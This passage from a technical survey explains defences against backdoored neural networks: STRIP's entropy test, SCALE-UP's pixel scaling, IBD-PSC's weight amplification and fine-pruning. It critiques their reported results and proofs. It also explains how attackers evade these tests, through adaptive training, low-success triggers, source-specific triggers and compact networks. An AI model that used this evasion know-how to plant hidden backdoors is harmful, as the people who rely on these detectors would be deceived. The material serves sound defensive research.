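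In a follow-up, *Design and Evaluation of a Multi-Domain Trojan Detection Method*, Gao, Kim and colleagues (2019) dropped the assumption that clean entropies are normally distributed. They sort the clean entropies and pick the threshold by rank, so with 2,000 clean inputs and an FRR of 1% the threshold is the 20th-lowest value. This works for any distribution, but at an FRR of 0.5% the threshold depends on just the ten lowest values. The version of STRIP in BackdoorBench, a software library for comparing attacks and defences, uses the smallest and largest clean entropies as thresholds, according to the documentation of *detection_infer.strip*. The defender then cannot directly control the FRR, and a single unusual clean image can determine how many triggered inputs the test misses. Results obtained this way are not comparable with those at an FRR of 1%.

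### Results on images

Gao and colleagues tested 2,000 clean and 2,000 triggered images per trigger and made 100 blends of each image. All five backdoors had an attack success rate (ASR) of at least 99.86%. The table gives the false acceptance rate (FAR).

| Dataset and trigger | Mean clean H | FAR at 2% FRR | FAR at 1% FRR | FAR at 0.5% FRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small square | 0.196 | 1.1% | 1.85% | not reported |
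| MNIST, heart over the whole image | 0.189 | 0% | 0% | 1.5% |
| CIFAR-10, small patch | 0.97 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, large pattern | 1.11 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GTSRB, small patch | 0.53 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Gao and colleagues write that an FRR of 1% always kept the FAR below 1%, but they report an FAR of 1.85% for the MNIST square. Elsewhere they give an average FAR of 0.46%, which looks like 1.85% divided by the four different triggers. Dividing by the five experiments would give 0.37%. Every miss at this setting came from one trigger, which neither average shows. The 1.85% represents 37 stamped digits, and since the trigger normally failed on only about 3 in 2,000, STRIP must have passed more than 30 digits on which the backdoor worked.

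On CIFAR-10, STRIP separated clean from triggered pictures by a wide margin. For the small patch, the lowest entropy of any clean picture was 0.029 bits, and the highest of any triggered picture was 0.000000008. This backdoor clearly produced the low entropy that STRIP tests for, although zero misses in 2,000 triggered pictures are still compatible with a true false acceptance rate (FAR) of up to about 0.15%.

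Gao and colleagues also tested STRIP on CIFAR-10 with the small patch made between 50% and 90% transparent, training a new model for each setting. At an FRR of 0.5%, STRIP missed no triggered pictures up to 80% transparency and 0.10% of them at 90%, where the patch is almost invisible. *Detecting Backdoor in Deep Neural Networks via Intentional Adversarial Perturbations* (2021), which proposes a rival test, reports a much lower detection rate for STRIP on GTSRB, 73.95%, and attributes this to blending diluting weak triggers.

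STRIP can in principle handle a large trigger, since it never tries to locate or reconstruct the trigger. Gao and colleagues laid a Hello Kitty picture with 70% transparency over each whole image. They report an FAR and FRR of zero, which a defender could reproduce by using the lowest clean entropy as the threshold. But the margin was tiny. The lowest clean entropy was 0.0035 bits and the highest triggered one was 0.0024, so the test would have missed a triggered image with slightly higher entropy. At a more ordinary FRR of 1%, the threshold would be higher and leave more room for error.

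The STRIP experiments also included a model with ten triggers. When each trigger had its own target class, the worst result was an FAR of 0.1% at an FRR of 0.5%, for the trigger that targeted "airplane". When all ten shared one target, STRIP caught every triggered picture. Extra triggers probably do little harm because STRIP examines one input at a time, and the other triggers are not in it. Neural Cleanse, by contrast, looks for a class that stands out from the rest, and its paper reports that it stops working when more than 36.9% of classes are targets.

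Gao and colleagues tested STRIP on their usual eight-layer CIFAR-10 network and on a shallow one with two convolutional layers and one dense layer. With the large pattern as trigger, STRIP missed 0.6% of triggered pictures on the shallow network at an FRR of 1%, and none on the deeper one. They conclude that detection improves with depth, but the shallow network was also less accurate on clean pictures (70% against about 88%), so the comparison can't separate the effect of depth from that of accuracy. Most of the pictures that STRIP missed no longer triggered the backdoor, so counting them as security failures makes the test look slightly worse than it was.

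### The number of blends and the running time

More blends make H more reliable but take more time. Gao and colleagues recommend increasing N until the standard deviation of H across clean images stops falling noticeably, a check that needs no triggered inputs. The spread in H comes partly from real differences between images and partly from the random choice of overlays. Only the second part shrinks as N grows, so once the standard deviation levels off, extra blends add little reliability.

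For the traffic-sign model, ten blends were enough to give every triggered image lower entropy than every clean one. Creating the ten blends took 0.1 milliseconds and classifying them took about 6 milliseconds, compared with 4.63 milliseconds for one ordinary prediction. A system that ran the test after the ordinary prediction would therefore take about 10.8 milliseconds per image, 2.3 times as long as without STRIP. Running the two in parallel could save time, but the system would still make eleven predictions per image.

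### Text, audio and other data

Gao, Kim and colleagues extended the test to text and audio as STRIP-ViTA (for vision, text and audio). On images, they showed that the overlays don't have to come from the model's own task. Traffic signs worked as overlays for a CIFAR-10 model, CIFAR-10 pictures worked for a traffic-sign model, and the test had no misses in either case. The defender still needs clean images from the model's own task to set the threshold.

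For audio, STRIP-ViTA adds a random clean recording to each copy of the input, much as STRIP blends images. Sentences can't be added together, so for text it replaces 70% of the words in each copy. For each copy, it draws a clean text, ranks its words by TF-IDF (a score that is high for words that are frequent in that text but rare in others), and puts the highest-ranked words into random positions in the copy.

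Gao, Kim and colleagues explain that the prediction should stay the same as long as the trigger word survives, but in their film-review task the trigger rarely survived whole. The inputs were 100 words long, and the trigger was seven words at fixed positions. With 70 random words replaced, all seven remain in only about one copy in 8,000, and on average about two do. The network must therefore have responded to parts of the trigger, which is more than the attack required. A one-word trigger would be missing from 70% of the copies. This could partly explain why the test missed more inputs when the trigger was short, although the one-word trigger also had an ASR of only 69.86%.

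The next table shows the FAR for three tasks. The film reviews have two classes, positive and negative, and the consumer complaints and spoken digits have ten classes each. An LSTM is a network that processes a text word by word.

| Task and network | FAR at 5% FRR | FAR at 3% FRR | FAR at 1% FRR | FAR at 0.5% FRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, LSTM, replacement words from either class | 6.50% | 10.3% | 24.0% | 32.6% |
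| Film reviews, LSTM, replacement words from the opposite class | 0.65% | 2.05% | 7.10% | 19.9% |
| Complaints, LSTM | 1.30% | 3.50% | 19.6% | 36.9% |
| Complaints, convolutional network | 0.05% | 0.15% | 6.10% | 13.1% |
| Spoken digits, convolutional network on the waveform | 4.05% | 5.30% | 7.10% | 9.85% |
| Spoken digits, convolutional network on the spectrogram | 4.65% | 5.45% | 7.80% | 9.35% |

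These results are much weaker than those on images, especially at a low FRR. This is partly because a few clean texts happened to have extremely low entropy, which lowers the threshold. Also, with only two classes, half of the random replacement texts come from the class that the model has already predicted, so they reinforce the prediction and make the model look suspiciously certain about clean reviews. Taking the words only from the opposite class cut the FAR at an FRR of 3% from 10.3% to 2.05%.

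Gao, Kim and colleagues report an average FAR of 1.1% for text and 3.55% for audio at an FRR of 3%. The three text models in the table average 1.9%, using the improved method for film reviews. Leaving out the complaints LSTM, the worst of the three, gives 1.1%. The audio figure is for the waveform model alone, after they excluded triggered recordings that the model didn't assign to the target class. With the same exclusion, the two audio models average 4.5%.

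They also tested a backdoored traffic-sign model published by other researchers. Its trigger was a white 2×2-pixel square, with an ASR of 97.44%. At an FRR of 3%, STRIP-ViTA missed 7.30% of triggered signs, far more than for the image models they trained themselves. They attribute this to the weaker attack, arguing that stronger attacks are easier to detect. But the trigger failed on only 2.56% of signs, so at least 4.7% carried a working trigger and still passed the test.

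Later work on speech suggests that the ASR alone doesn't determine how well the test works. Xin and Lv (2026), in *SpeechGuard*, adjusted the audio test by scaling every added recording so that the input has ten times its energy. Otherwise, the same recording could drown out a quiet input and barely affect a loud one. They trained twelve backdoored models, all with an ASR above 99%. At an FRR of 1%, the FAR was between 0% and 1.5% for the six purely convolutional models, but between 2.9% and 16.1% for the six that combined convolution with an LSTM and an attention mechanism. These figures don't support the claim by Gao, Kim and colleagues that their method is insensitive to a model's architecture, and neither does the gap they found between their two complaints models.

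The perturbation can also be poorly suited to the data. *Jigsaw Puzzle* (2022) applied STRIP to a malware classifier whose inputs are long lists of zeros and ones, mostly zeros. Against a conventional backdoor, STRIP reached an AUROC of 0.801, well below its near-perfect separation on images. Adding two such lists can easily produce an input unlike any real program, which may make the classifier uncertain even when the trigger is present.

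### Backdoors and models that the test misses

Gao and colleagues name source-specific triggers as STRIP's main limitation. They tested it on their CIFAR-10 backdoor with seven source classes. The entropies of triggered and clean pictures had visibly different distributions, and a picture with extremely low entropy was more likely to carry the trigger. But Gao and colleagues concluded that a defender would need triggered examples to exploit the difference reliably. A plausible explanation is that such a backdoor responds to the trigger together with the features of a source class, and blending in another picture leaves the trigger visible but weakens those features.

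They also built an attack to evade STRIP, which made the entropies of clean and triggered pictures similar while keeping an ASR of 99.95%. They argue that the defender would still notice a problem, because the entropies of clean pictures were no longer normally distributed and always exceeded 3 bits, close to the maximum of 3.32 for ten classes. The ordinary model with the same trigger had averaged 1.11. An average that close to the maximum should arouse suspicion, but checking for it is a different test from the one in the algorithm. They give no threshold or false-alarm rate for this test, and another attack might not produce the same abnormal entropies.

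An attacker might also accept a trigger that works less often. *Low-ASR Backdoors* (2026) reports that STRIP clearly separated triggered from clean inputs when the ASR was high but not when it was low. Gao, Kim and colleagues had anticipated this trade-off and thought it would deter attackers, since a less reliable trigger is less useful. How much it deters them depends on the setting, because an attacker who can try again after a failure may not need a trigger that works every time.

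Training choices made for legitimate reasons can have a similar effect. In *Like Oil and Water*, Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested STRIP on a backdoored model trained to perform well on under-represented groups, such as water birds photographed on land. No threshold caught the triggered pictures without also flagging clean ones. They suspect the cause is the strong regularisation that this training requires, a penalty on large weights that leaves the model unsure about all inputs. If they are right, the over-fitting premise fails here for a reason unrelated to the attacker. The explanation is uncertain, however, because the trigger worked only about 20% of the time in their main experiment on these bird pictures. With only two classes, the bird classifier also has the problem that Gao, Kim and colleagues found with film reviews.

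### How many alarms are real

Gao, Kim and colleagues expect triggered inputs to be very rare compared with legitimate ones. This matters a great deal for a test that runs on every input. Let π be the share of inputs that carry a trigger. The share of alarms that are real is

π(1 − FAR) / [π(1 − FAR) + (1 − π)FRR].

With one triggered input in 1,000 and both error rates at 1%, about 9% of alarms are real, practically the same as in the earlier example, where the detector caught every triggered input. If one input in 10,000 is triggered, the share falls to about 1%.

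The FRR therefore matters far more here than the FAR. With one triggered input in 1,000, lowering the FRR to 0.1% would raise the share of real alarms to 50%. Whether the defender can lower the FRR without missing many triggered inputs depends on how well the test separates them from clean ones. For the small patch on CIFAR-10, the defender could use the lowest of the 2,000 clean entropies as the threshold. About one new clean picture in 2,000 should then fall below it, giving about 50 false alarms for every 100 real ones. On MNIST, an FRR of 0.1% isn't possible with the original method, because the threshold would be negative.

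The complaints LSTM shows how bad the trade-off can get. The table applies the error rates measured for this model to 100,000 complaints, 100 of which carry the trigger.

| FRR | Triggered complaints caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99 | 4,995 | 1.9% |
| 3% | 97 | 2,997 | 3.1% |
| 1% | 80 | 999 | 7.4% |
| 0.5% | 63 | 500 | 11.2% |

At the strictest setting, the test misses more than a third of the triggered complaints, and almost nine alarms in ten are still false.

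Gao and colleagues also suggest that catching a triggered input makes it very likely that the model has a backdoor. A single alarm is poor evidence of that, since the test also flags about 1% of inputs to a clean model. With one triggered input in 1,000, a backdoor raises the share of flagged inputs only from 1% to 1.1%, a difference that a small error in the threshold would hide. The entropy is more informative than the number of alarms. An input to the CIFAR-10 model that scores 0.2 bits could easily be an unusual clean picture, but none of the 2,000 clean pictures scored close to the triggered ones. A defender with limited time should therefore check the lowest scores first.

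## Tests that amplify the input or the network's weights

STRIP fails when blending destroys the trigger. Guo and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10 against six attacks. It reached an AUROC of 0.989 for BadNets but only 0.671 for TUAP, a clean-label attack whose trigger is a perturbation covering the whole image. It did no better than chance on WaNet (0.475) and ISSBA (0.498).

A bright patch stays recognisable under an overlay. WaNet's warp is harder to recognise because the overlay adds lines and edges that are not warped. Blending weakens ISSBA's faint noise and changes the picture that the noise was made for. With both WaNet and ISSBA, the network probably stops responding to the trigger, so its predictions become as uncertain as for a clean picture.

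Two later tests add nothing to the picture. SCALE-UP makes its pixels brighter, and IBD-PSC makes some of the network's weights larger.

### Multiplying the pixels (SCALE-UP)

Earlier work found that brightening a trigger doesn't weaken a backdoor and can even strengthen it. A defender doesn't know where the trigger is, so Guo and colleagues multiplied every pixel value. In a clean network, confidence in the original label fell as the multiplier grew, whether or not the picture carried a trigger. In networks with a BadNets or ISSBA backdoor, it fell for clean pictures but stayed fairly stable for triggered ones.

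SCALE-UP turns this into a test with five steps.

1. It records the label C(x) that the model gives the input x.
2. It multiplies all pixels by 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11 in turn, and clips any value above the legal maximum to that maximum.
3. It runs the model on the five copies.
4. It computes the share of copies that keep the original label, SPC(x) = (1/|S|) Σ_{n∈S} 1[C(n·x) = C(x)], where S is the set of multipliers and 1[…] is 1 if the labels match and 0 otherwise.
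5. It flags x if this score is above a threshold.

Suppose the model labels a picture and its first four copies "horse", but labels the copy multiplied by 11 "truck". Four of the five copies keep the original label, so the score is 0.8. A threshold of 0.7 would flag the picture, but a threshold of 0.8 would not.

With five copies there are only six possible scores, which makes it hard to set a low false rejection rate (FRR). If more than 1% of clean inputs score 1, the only way to keep the FRR within 1% is to set the threshold so high that the test flags nothing. *IDEA* (2026) describes this outcome for a version of SCALE-UP adapted to agents that operate software through its graphical interface. With the threshold set for an FRR of 1%, the test flagged no steps, clean or triggered.

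Clean pictures of some classes also keep their label more often than those of others. If the defender has some clean pictures of each class, SCALE-UP can correct for this using the mean μ and standard deviation σ of their scores. The usual correction is (SPC − μ)/σ, but Guo and colleagues print SPC − μ/σ, almost certainly a misprint. Suppose two classes both have a mean of 0.4, but their standard deviations are 0.1 and 0.4. A score of 0.8 is 4 standard deviations above the mean in the first class and only 1 in the second, so it is much more suspicious in the first. The printed formula gives −3.2 and −0.2, which reverses the order. Their formula for σ also subtracts the mean score from the picture itself instead of from its score. They say they balance the two terms of the correction automatically but don't explain how, so anyone repeating the test should follow their released code.

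The table gives their AUROCs. The label-consistent attack is by Turner and colleagues, and PhysicalBA uses a patch whose position and appearance can change between training and use. The corrected version had 100 clean images per class.

| Attack | CIFAR-10: STRIP | CIFAR-10: SCALE-UP | CIFAR-10: corrected | TinyImageNet: STRIP | TinyImageNet: SCALE-UP | TinyImageNet: corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
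| BadNets | 0.989 | 0.971 | 0.971 | 0.959 | 0.936 | 0.947 |
| Label-consistent | 0.941 | 0.947 | 0.954 | 0.939 | 0.904 | 0.911 |
| PhysicalBA | 0.971 | 0.969 | 0.970 | 0.959 | 0.939 | 0.939 |
| TUAP | 0.671 | 0.816 | 0.830 | 0.638 | 0.763 | 0.763 |
| WaNet | 0.475 | 0.918 | 0.925 | 0.501 | 0.943 | 0.946 |
| ISSBA | 0.498 | 0.945 | 0.945 | 0.471 | 0.948 | 0.949 |

STRIP matched or slightly outperformed SCALE-UP on most of the patches. SCALE-UP's advantage is in the last three rows. The class correction never added more than 0.014, though Guo and colleagues trained the networks for the two versions differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the correction's effect.

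The multiplication itself seems to matter. Replacing it with random noise of increasing strength left the AUROC on CIFAR-10 at 0.939 for BadNets but lowered it to 0.497 for WaNet and 0.421 for ISSBA. The paper has no theory of why noise works so much worse.

SCALE-UP also works on models in which every class is a target, where its AUROC was still at least 0.883. MM-BD's p-value can't handle this case.

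### A theorem about a half-poisoned training set

Guo and colleagues support SCALE-UP with a theorem. They replace the network with kernel regression, which predicts by comparing an input with every training example. The similarity of two pictures is K(x, z) = exp(−2γ‖x − z‖²), where γ is a positive constant, so it shrinks quickly with distance. The predicted probability of the target class t is

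φ_t(x) = [Σ_{clean, class t} K(x, x_i) + Σ_{poisoned} K(x, x_j)] / [Σ_{all clean} K(x, x_i) + Σ_{poisoned} K(x, x_j)].

According to the theorem, as the number of poisoned examples N_p approaches the number of clean examples N_b, the model assigns a triggered picture to the target class for any multiplier n ≥ 1 the defender applies.

The proof shows that a multiplied triggered picture is, on average, more similar to the poisoned examples than to the clean ones. If the two groups are equally large, this is enough to push φ_t above one half. With fewer poisoned examples, the average similarity to them must be more than N_b/N_p times the average similarity to the clean ones. That factor is 9 at a poisoning rate of 10%, 19 at 5% and 249 at 0.4%, but the proof establishes only that the ratio of the similarities exceeds 1. The theorem therefore doesn't establish that the label survives at such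 rates, including the 5% to 10% used in the main experiments. The label could well survive, because the target class can win among ten classes with φ_t below one half.

The step from n = 1 to larger multipliers also assumes that the differences between trigger and clean pixels, weighted by the trigger's brightness, average to about zero. Suppose pixels run from 0 to 1, the trigger is a grey patch at 0.4, and the clean pictures are at 0.8 in the same place. Multiplying by 3 takes the patch to 1.2, which is 0.4 from the clean pictures and 0.8 from the original trigger. In that region, the multiplied picture is closer to the clean examples than to the trigger, which is the opposite of what the proof requires.

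The proof also does not account for clipping. Its formula for a triggered image covers patches and blended patterns, but not the warps and image-specific noise on which SCALE-UP most clearly beat STRIP.

The experiment with a low poisoning rate is better evidence. Guo and colleagues lowered the poisoning rate of a BadNets attack on CIFAR-10 to 0.4%, about 200 pictures, where the attack success rate (ASR) was below 70%. SCALE-UP's AUROC was above 0.95 on the triggered pictures that the network assigned to the target class, and above 0.8 on all triggered pictures. So the effect exists far outside the range of the theorem. They conclude that SCALE-UP works even when the network hasn't over-fitted the trigger. Elsewhere in the paper, however, they list over-fitting as a requirement and warn that detection may degrade sharply when the ASR is low. These statements could both be true if detection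 depends on how firmly the network responds to a trigger that works, not on how often the trigger works.

An attacker who knows about SCALE-UP can evade it. Guo and colleagues built such an attack, which lowered SCALE-UP's AUROC to 0.467. They say that a little random noise disables this attack's trigger but hardly affects an ordinary one. Adding noise would protect the user, but it is a separate defence, and the defender would have to apply it to every input because SCALE-UP no longer flags the triggered ones.

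### What clipping does to a picture

Hou, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *IBD-PSC*, trace many of SCALE-UP's errors to the limited range of pixel values. On the usual scale from 0 to 255, a black pixel stays at 0 when multiplied, and a white one can't go above 255. A clean image made up mostly of black and white pixels therefore hardly changes and keeps its label, so it looks as if it contains a trigger.

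SCALE-UP can also miss triggered pictures. Multiplying pixel values by 3 turns every value above 85 into 255, and multiplying by 11 does the same to every value above 23. Large parts of the picture go blank, and a white square on a light background disappears. The label then changes, so SCALE-UP passes the picture as clean.

Guo and colleagues noticed that SCALE-UP can fail on MNIST and GTSRB, and suspected that networks also over-fit the clean images when a dataset is simple. Clipping may be the simpler explanation for MNIST, since its digits are mostly black and white.

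SCALE-UP raises too many false alarms to be run on every input, even when its AUROC is high. Hou and colleagues tested it against eight attacks on CIFAR-10 and found that it flagged between 19% and 29% of clean pictures from non-target classes, and between 54% and 94% of those from the target class. For BadNets, where the AUROC was 0.962, the figures were 29% and 73%.

### Multiplying the weights (IBD-PSC)

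Weights have no upper limit, so Hou and colleagues leave the picture alone and amplify the network. They choose the batch normalisation layers, which most modern image classifiers contain. Such a layer standardises a feature a and then rescales it:

b = γ(a − μ)/√(σ² + ε) + β.

Here μ and σ are the feature's mean and standard deviation, ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and γ and β are weights learned in training (this γ is unrelated to the one in the kernel). Multiplying γ and β by 1.5 makes b 1.5 times as large.

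Amplifying a single layer was unreliable because the factor needed varied widely between layers and attacks. Hou and colleagues therefore amplify many consecutive layers by a small factor, 1.5, so that the effect accumulates. They start from the last layer because triggers often show up as complicated features deep in the network. Starting from the first layer worked poorly against several attacks, and amplifying every layer made the test useless against some of them.

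The procedure has a preparatory part (steps 1 and 2) and a part that runs on every input.

1. Amplify the last layer, then the last two, then the last three, and so on, until the network misclassifies more than 60% of a small set of clean pictures (100 in the experiments). Call the number of amplified layers k.
2. Make five networks, with the last k, k + 1, k + 2, k + 3 and k + 4 layers amplified.
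3. For an input x, record the label y′ that the original network predicts.
4. Average the probability that the five amplified networks give to y′.
5. Flag x if the average is above 0.9.

The score is PSC(x) = (1/n) Σ_{i=k}^{k+n−1} p_i(y′), where n is 5 and p_i(y′) is the probability of y′ with i layers amplified. (The paper starts the sum at i = 1, which would give too many terms.) Suppose the original network labels a picture "7", and the five amplified networks give that label probabilities of 0.7, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. The average is 0.3, so the picture passes. A triggered picture might get 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.96 and 0.95, an average of 0.97.

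Unlike SCALE-UP, IBD-PSC uses confidence as well as labels. In a variant that counted only labels, the FRR for BadNets rose from 1.9% to 9.8% on ordinary classes. To run IBD-PSC, the defender needs the weights, some clean pictures, and either five times the memory or five times the computing time.

### Why amplification should favour the target class

Hou and colleagues also offer a theorem. They assume that each class's features follow a Gaussian distribution, and argue that the target class must have the widest one, because the network has to assign triggered pictures from all over the feature space to that class. Points far from the centre of a mixture of Gaussians most probably come from the widest. For example, suppose one class has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the target class has mean 3 and standard deviation 2. A point at −10 is closer to the first mean, but the target class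 is far more likely to have produced it. Amplification makes features large, so beyond some size the network should assign every picture to the target class. Clean pictures then change to the target label, which triggered pictures already have.

The proof assumes the trigger's norm is far below 1 when pixel values run from 0 to 1. Changing one colour pixel from black to white gives a norm of √3, about 1.7, so the assumption doesn't hold for an ordinary patch.

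In a fairly direct test of the theorem, Hou and colleagues multiplied the weights of one layer at a time by up to 100,000, for three layers and four attacks. At the largest factor, the model assigned at least 94% of clean pictures to the target class in ten of the twelve combinations, as predicted. In the other two, it assigned only 29% and 0.4%, and these figures had almost stopped rising.

IBD-PSC usually doesn't flag clean pictures that really belong to the target class, although the theorem implies that it should. If large features always lead to the target class, these pictures should keep their label under amplification. Yet their FRR was only 0.2% for BadNets, 17% for ISSBA and 18% for a blended trigger. Amplification had moved most of them into another class that is hard for the network to classify, such as "cat", a result Hou and colleagues call unexpected. Only the WaNet result,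 69%, looks like what the theorem predicts. Something other than the theorem must therefore explain much of the detection at the moderate amplification that IBD-PSC uses. Perhaps the network's response to the trigger is simply more stable than its response to natural features. That would be the confidence claim again, but these experiments don't isolate it.

### Results of IBD-PSC

Hou and colleagues tested IBD-PSC and SCALE-UP against seven attacks on each of CIFAR-10, GTSRB and a 200-class subset of ImageNet. IBD-PSC's AUROC was never below 0.940. SCALE-UP's ranged from 0.644 to 0.969 on CIFAR-10 and was as low as 0.322 against the input-aware attack on the ImageNet subset. (The paper's reported average for SCALE-UP on CIFAR-10 is 0.731, but the seven figures average 0.874.) SCALE-UP's AUROC against WaNet on CIFAR-10 was 0.672, compared with the 0.918 that Guo and colleagues had reported.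 Hou and colleagues trained WaNet in a mode intended to make it harder to detect, which may account for part of the gap.

On clean models, IBD-PSC wrongly flagged between 2.1% and 3.0% of CIFAR-10 pictures, about 0.3% of pictures from the ImageNet subset and between 6.1% and 7.0% of traffic signs. Hou and colleagues attribute the traffic-sign rate to over-fitting, because a network that has learned simple clean pictures very thoroughly stays confident about them even when its weights are amplified. If they are right, the test loses accuracy when over-fitting isn't confined to the trigger.

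IBD-PSC detected BadNets even when little of the training data was poisoned, with an AUROC of 0.955 at a poisoning rate of 0.5%. The trigger still worked every time, though, so this result doesn't show how well IBD-PSC detects weak backdoors. WaNet's trigger worked on only 3.9% of pictures at the same rate. Hou and colleagues excluded the triggered pictures on which the trigger failed, and report an AUROC of 0.936 and a detection rate of 79.1% at an FRR of 86.4%. These figures can't all be correct, since a detector with that detection rate and FRR has an AUROC of at most 0.82. At a poisoning rate of 1%, WaNet's trigger worked on 28.6% of pictures, and IBD-PSC detected all of those at an FRR of 12.9%.

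Hou and colleagues designed attacks to evade the test, and the lowest AUROC they report against these attacks is 0.819. They attribute this resilience to the layer search, which adapts to each network.

The method can also clean a training set. The user trains a network on the suspect data, runs the test on every training picture, deletes those it flags and retrains. On CIFAR-10, this caught all the poisoned pictures from three attacks and cut the attack success rate to 0.9% or less. It deleted between 7,985 and 9,119 pictures, of which about 5,000 were poisoned.

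### Later tests of both methods

Le, Zhang and colleagues (2025) retested all three detectors on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB in *TED++*. They were proposing a rival detector, but two of them had also worked on IBD-PSC. The table gives the AUROCs they reported for six of the nine attacks. In the SSDT attack, the trigger differs for every picture and works only on chosen source classes.

| Attack | CIFAR-10: STRIP | CIFAR-10: SCALE-UP | CIFAR-10: IBD-PSC | GTSRB: STRIP | GTSRB: SCALE-UP | GTSRB: IBD-PSC |
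|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.641 | 0.964 | 0.996 | 0.953 | 0.903 | 0.964 |
| Blended | 0.739 | 0.688 | 0.995 | 0.915 | 0.622 | 0.912 |
| WaNet | 0.456 | 0.725 | 0.974 | 0.456 | 0.301 | 0.886 |
| Input-aware | 0.987 | 0.966 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.897 | 0.963 |
| TaCT | 0.460 | 0.600 | 0.834 | 0.425 | 0.497 | 0.488 |
| SSDT | 0.492 | 0.497 | 0.485 | 0.511 | 0.510 | 0.531 |

IBD-PSC remained the best of the three on CIFAR-10 for every attack in the table except SSDT, which none of them could detect. On TinyImageNet, IBD-PSC's AUROC for SSDT was 0.335. Source-specific backdoors probably escape these tests for the same reason they escape STRIP, since amplification also distorts the source-class features the trigger depends on.

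The earlier papers had reported better detection of such backdoors. Guo and colleagues reported 0.971 for SCALE-UP against a source-specific attack on CIFAR-10, but Hou and colleagues found that it scored 0.614 against TaCT, close to the 0.600 that Le and colleagues measured. Hou and colleagues reported 0.986 for IBD-PSC against TaCT, well above the 0.834 in the retest.

STRIP's results vary even more. Three papers report its AUROC against BadNets on CIFAR-10 as 0.989, 0.931 and 0.641. Differences this large between tests of the same detector on nominally the same attack suggest that training and implementation details matter a great deal, and that small differences between methods in any one paper mean little.

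Le and colleagues also report the F1 score, which is high only if a detector catches most triggered inputs and most of the inputs it flags are triggered. For the blended attack on GTSRB, IBD-PSC had an AUROC of 0.912 but an F1 of only 0.36. Its scores separated triggered pictures from clean ones well, but the threshold was a poor choice for that network.

Both methods also perform worse when some classes have far more training pictures than others. In a comparison in *RPP* (2026), IBD-PSC's detection results against ten attacks ranged from 69% to 99% with balanced classes and from 30% to 56% at an imbalance ratio of 200. SCALE-UP and STRIP also did much worse overall.

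*STEP* (2026) reports that SCALE-UP did no better than chance on a speaker-recognition model, with an AUROC of almost exactly 0.5 for all seven attacks, while STRIP reached at least 0.99 for two triggers that add a sound to the recording. The paper attributes SCALE-UP's failure to normalisation. An image classifier usually adjusts its inputs by constants computed from the whole dataset, so a brightened picture is still brighter when it reaches the network. If a speech model adjusts each recording by its own loudness, turning up the volume doesn't change the network's input, and clean and triggered recordings all keep their labels.

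## Pruning neurons that clean data leave dormant

STRIP, SCALE-UP and IBD-PSC flag suspicious inputs but leave the backdoor in the network. Fine-pruning, which Liu and colleagues proposed in 2018, is meant to remove it. The method relies on the separate-neurons claim, that the backdoor sits in neurons that stay inactive on clean inputs.

In a face-recognition network and a speech network, Liu and colleagues found neurons that activate only when the trigger is present, as Gu and colleagues had in their traffic-sign network. All three networks use the ReLU function, which turns negative values into zero, so a neuron's output is either positive ("active") or zero ("dormant"). Liu and colleagues took the trigger-only neurons as evidence that the attack uses spare capacity, meaning neurons that the ordinary task doesn't need and that a defender could remove without knowing the trigger.

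The layer in which such neurons appear depends on the task. In their MNIST networks, Gu and colleagues found first-layer filters that seemed to recognise only the trigger. In their traffic-sign network, they found neurons dedicated to the trigger only in the last convolutional layer. They suggest that this network needed several layers to detect the trigger because signs and stickers appear at many sizes and angles.

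They also have some evidence that these neurons help cause the wrong answers. They amplified the trigger neurons in the original network, which was trained on American signs, and then retrained it for Swedish ones. At the strongest amplification, accuracy on triggered signs fell from 61.6% to 30.8%. Accuracy on clean signs also fell, from 74.9% to 59.4%, which should not happen if the neurons are inactive on clean signs. Either the neurons were already slightly active on clean signs, or the amplification pushed some of them above zero.

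### The pruning algorithm

For a convolutional layer, "neuron" here means a whole output channel, which holds one filter's responses across the image. The pruning part of the defence has four steps.

1. Run the network on clean validation inputs and record the average activation of each neuron in the last convolutional layer.
2. Remove the neuron with the lowest average.
3. Measure the accuracy of the pruned network on the validation inputs.
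4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the accuracy falls below a limit chosen in advance.

Liu and colleagues prune the last convolutional layer because later layers encode features more sparsely, so removing a neuron there has a larger effect. The procedure takes little compute because it requires running the network but not training it. In their experiments, they stopped pruning once clean accuracy had dropped by more than 4%. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) still uses the ranking in its fine-pruning baseline, pruning as much as possible while keeping the model's score on clean data within 2.5% of the original.

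The method assumes that the validation data contains no triggers and that the network is larger than it needs to be. *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* (2019), a review, questions both assumptions. If the validation data comes from the same poisoned source as the training data, it may also contain triggers, in which case the backdoor neurons would not look dormant. The network has room for pruning only because the user fixes its size in advance. An attacker who chose the size could make the network so compact that any pruning would reduce its accuracy.

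### Five neurons and three phases

In this invented example, the last convolutional layer has five neurons, and the network starts with a clean accuracy of 98% and an attack success rate (ASR) of 99%. The defender removes neurons in order from the top of the table.

| Neuron | Average activation, clean | Average activation, triggered | Clean accuracy after removal | ASR after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
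| A | 0 | 0 | 98% | 99% |
| B | 0.1 | 4.0 | 98% | 40% |
| C | 0.8 | 0.7 | 91% | 40% |
| D | 1.5 | 3.5 | not removed | not removed |
| E | 2.4 | 2.3 | not removed | not removed |

Liu and colleagues describe three phases of pruning. The defender first removes neurons like A, which neither clean nor triggered inputs activate, and nothing changes. The defender then removes neurons like B, which only triggered inputs activate, and the ASR falls while clean accuracy stays the same. Finally, the defender starts removing neurons like C, which are needed for the ordinary task, and stops because clean accuracy has dropped too far.

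Neuron D also contributes to the backdoor. It is more than twice as active on triggered inputs as on clean ones. But the defender has no triggered inputs and sees only the clean column, where D looks like one of the most useful neurons in the layer. The 40% of attacks that still succeed depend on D. If the backdoor used D alone, pruning would damage the network's ordinary performance before it affected the ASR.

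The defender can't see the attack success rate either, so they can't tell when the second phase has ended. They have to keep pruning until clean accuracy drops.

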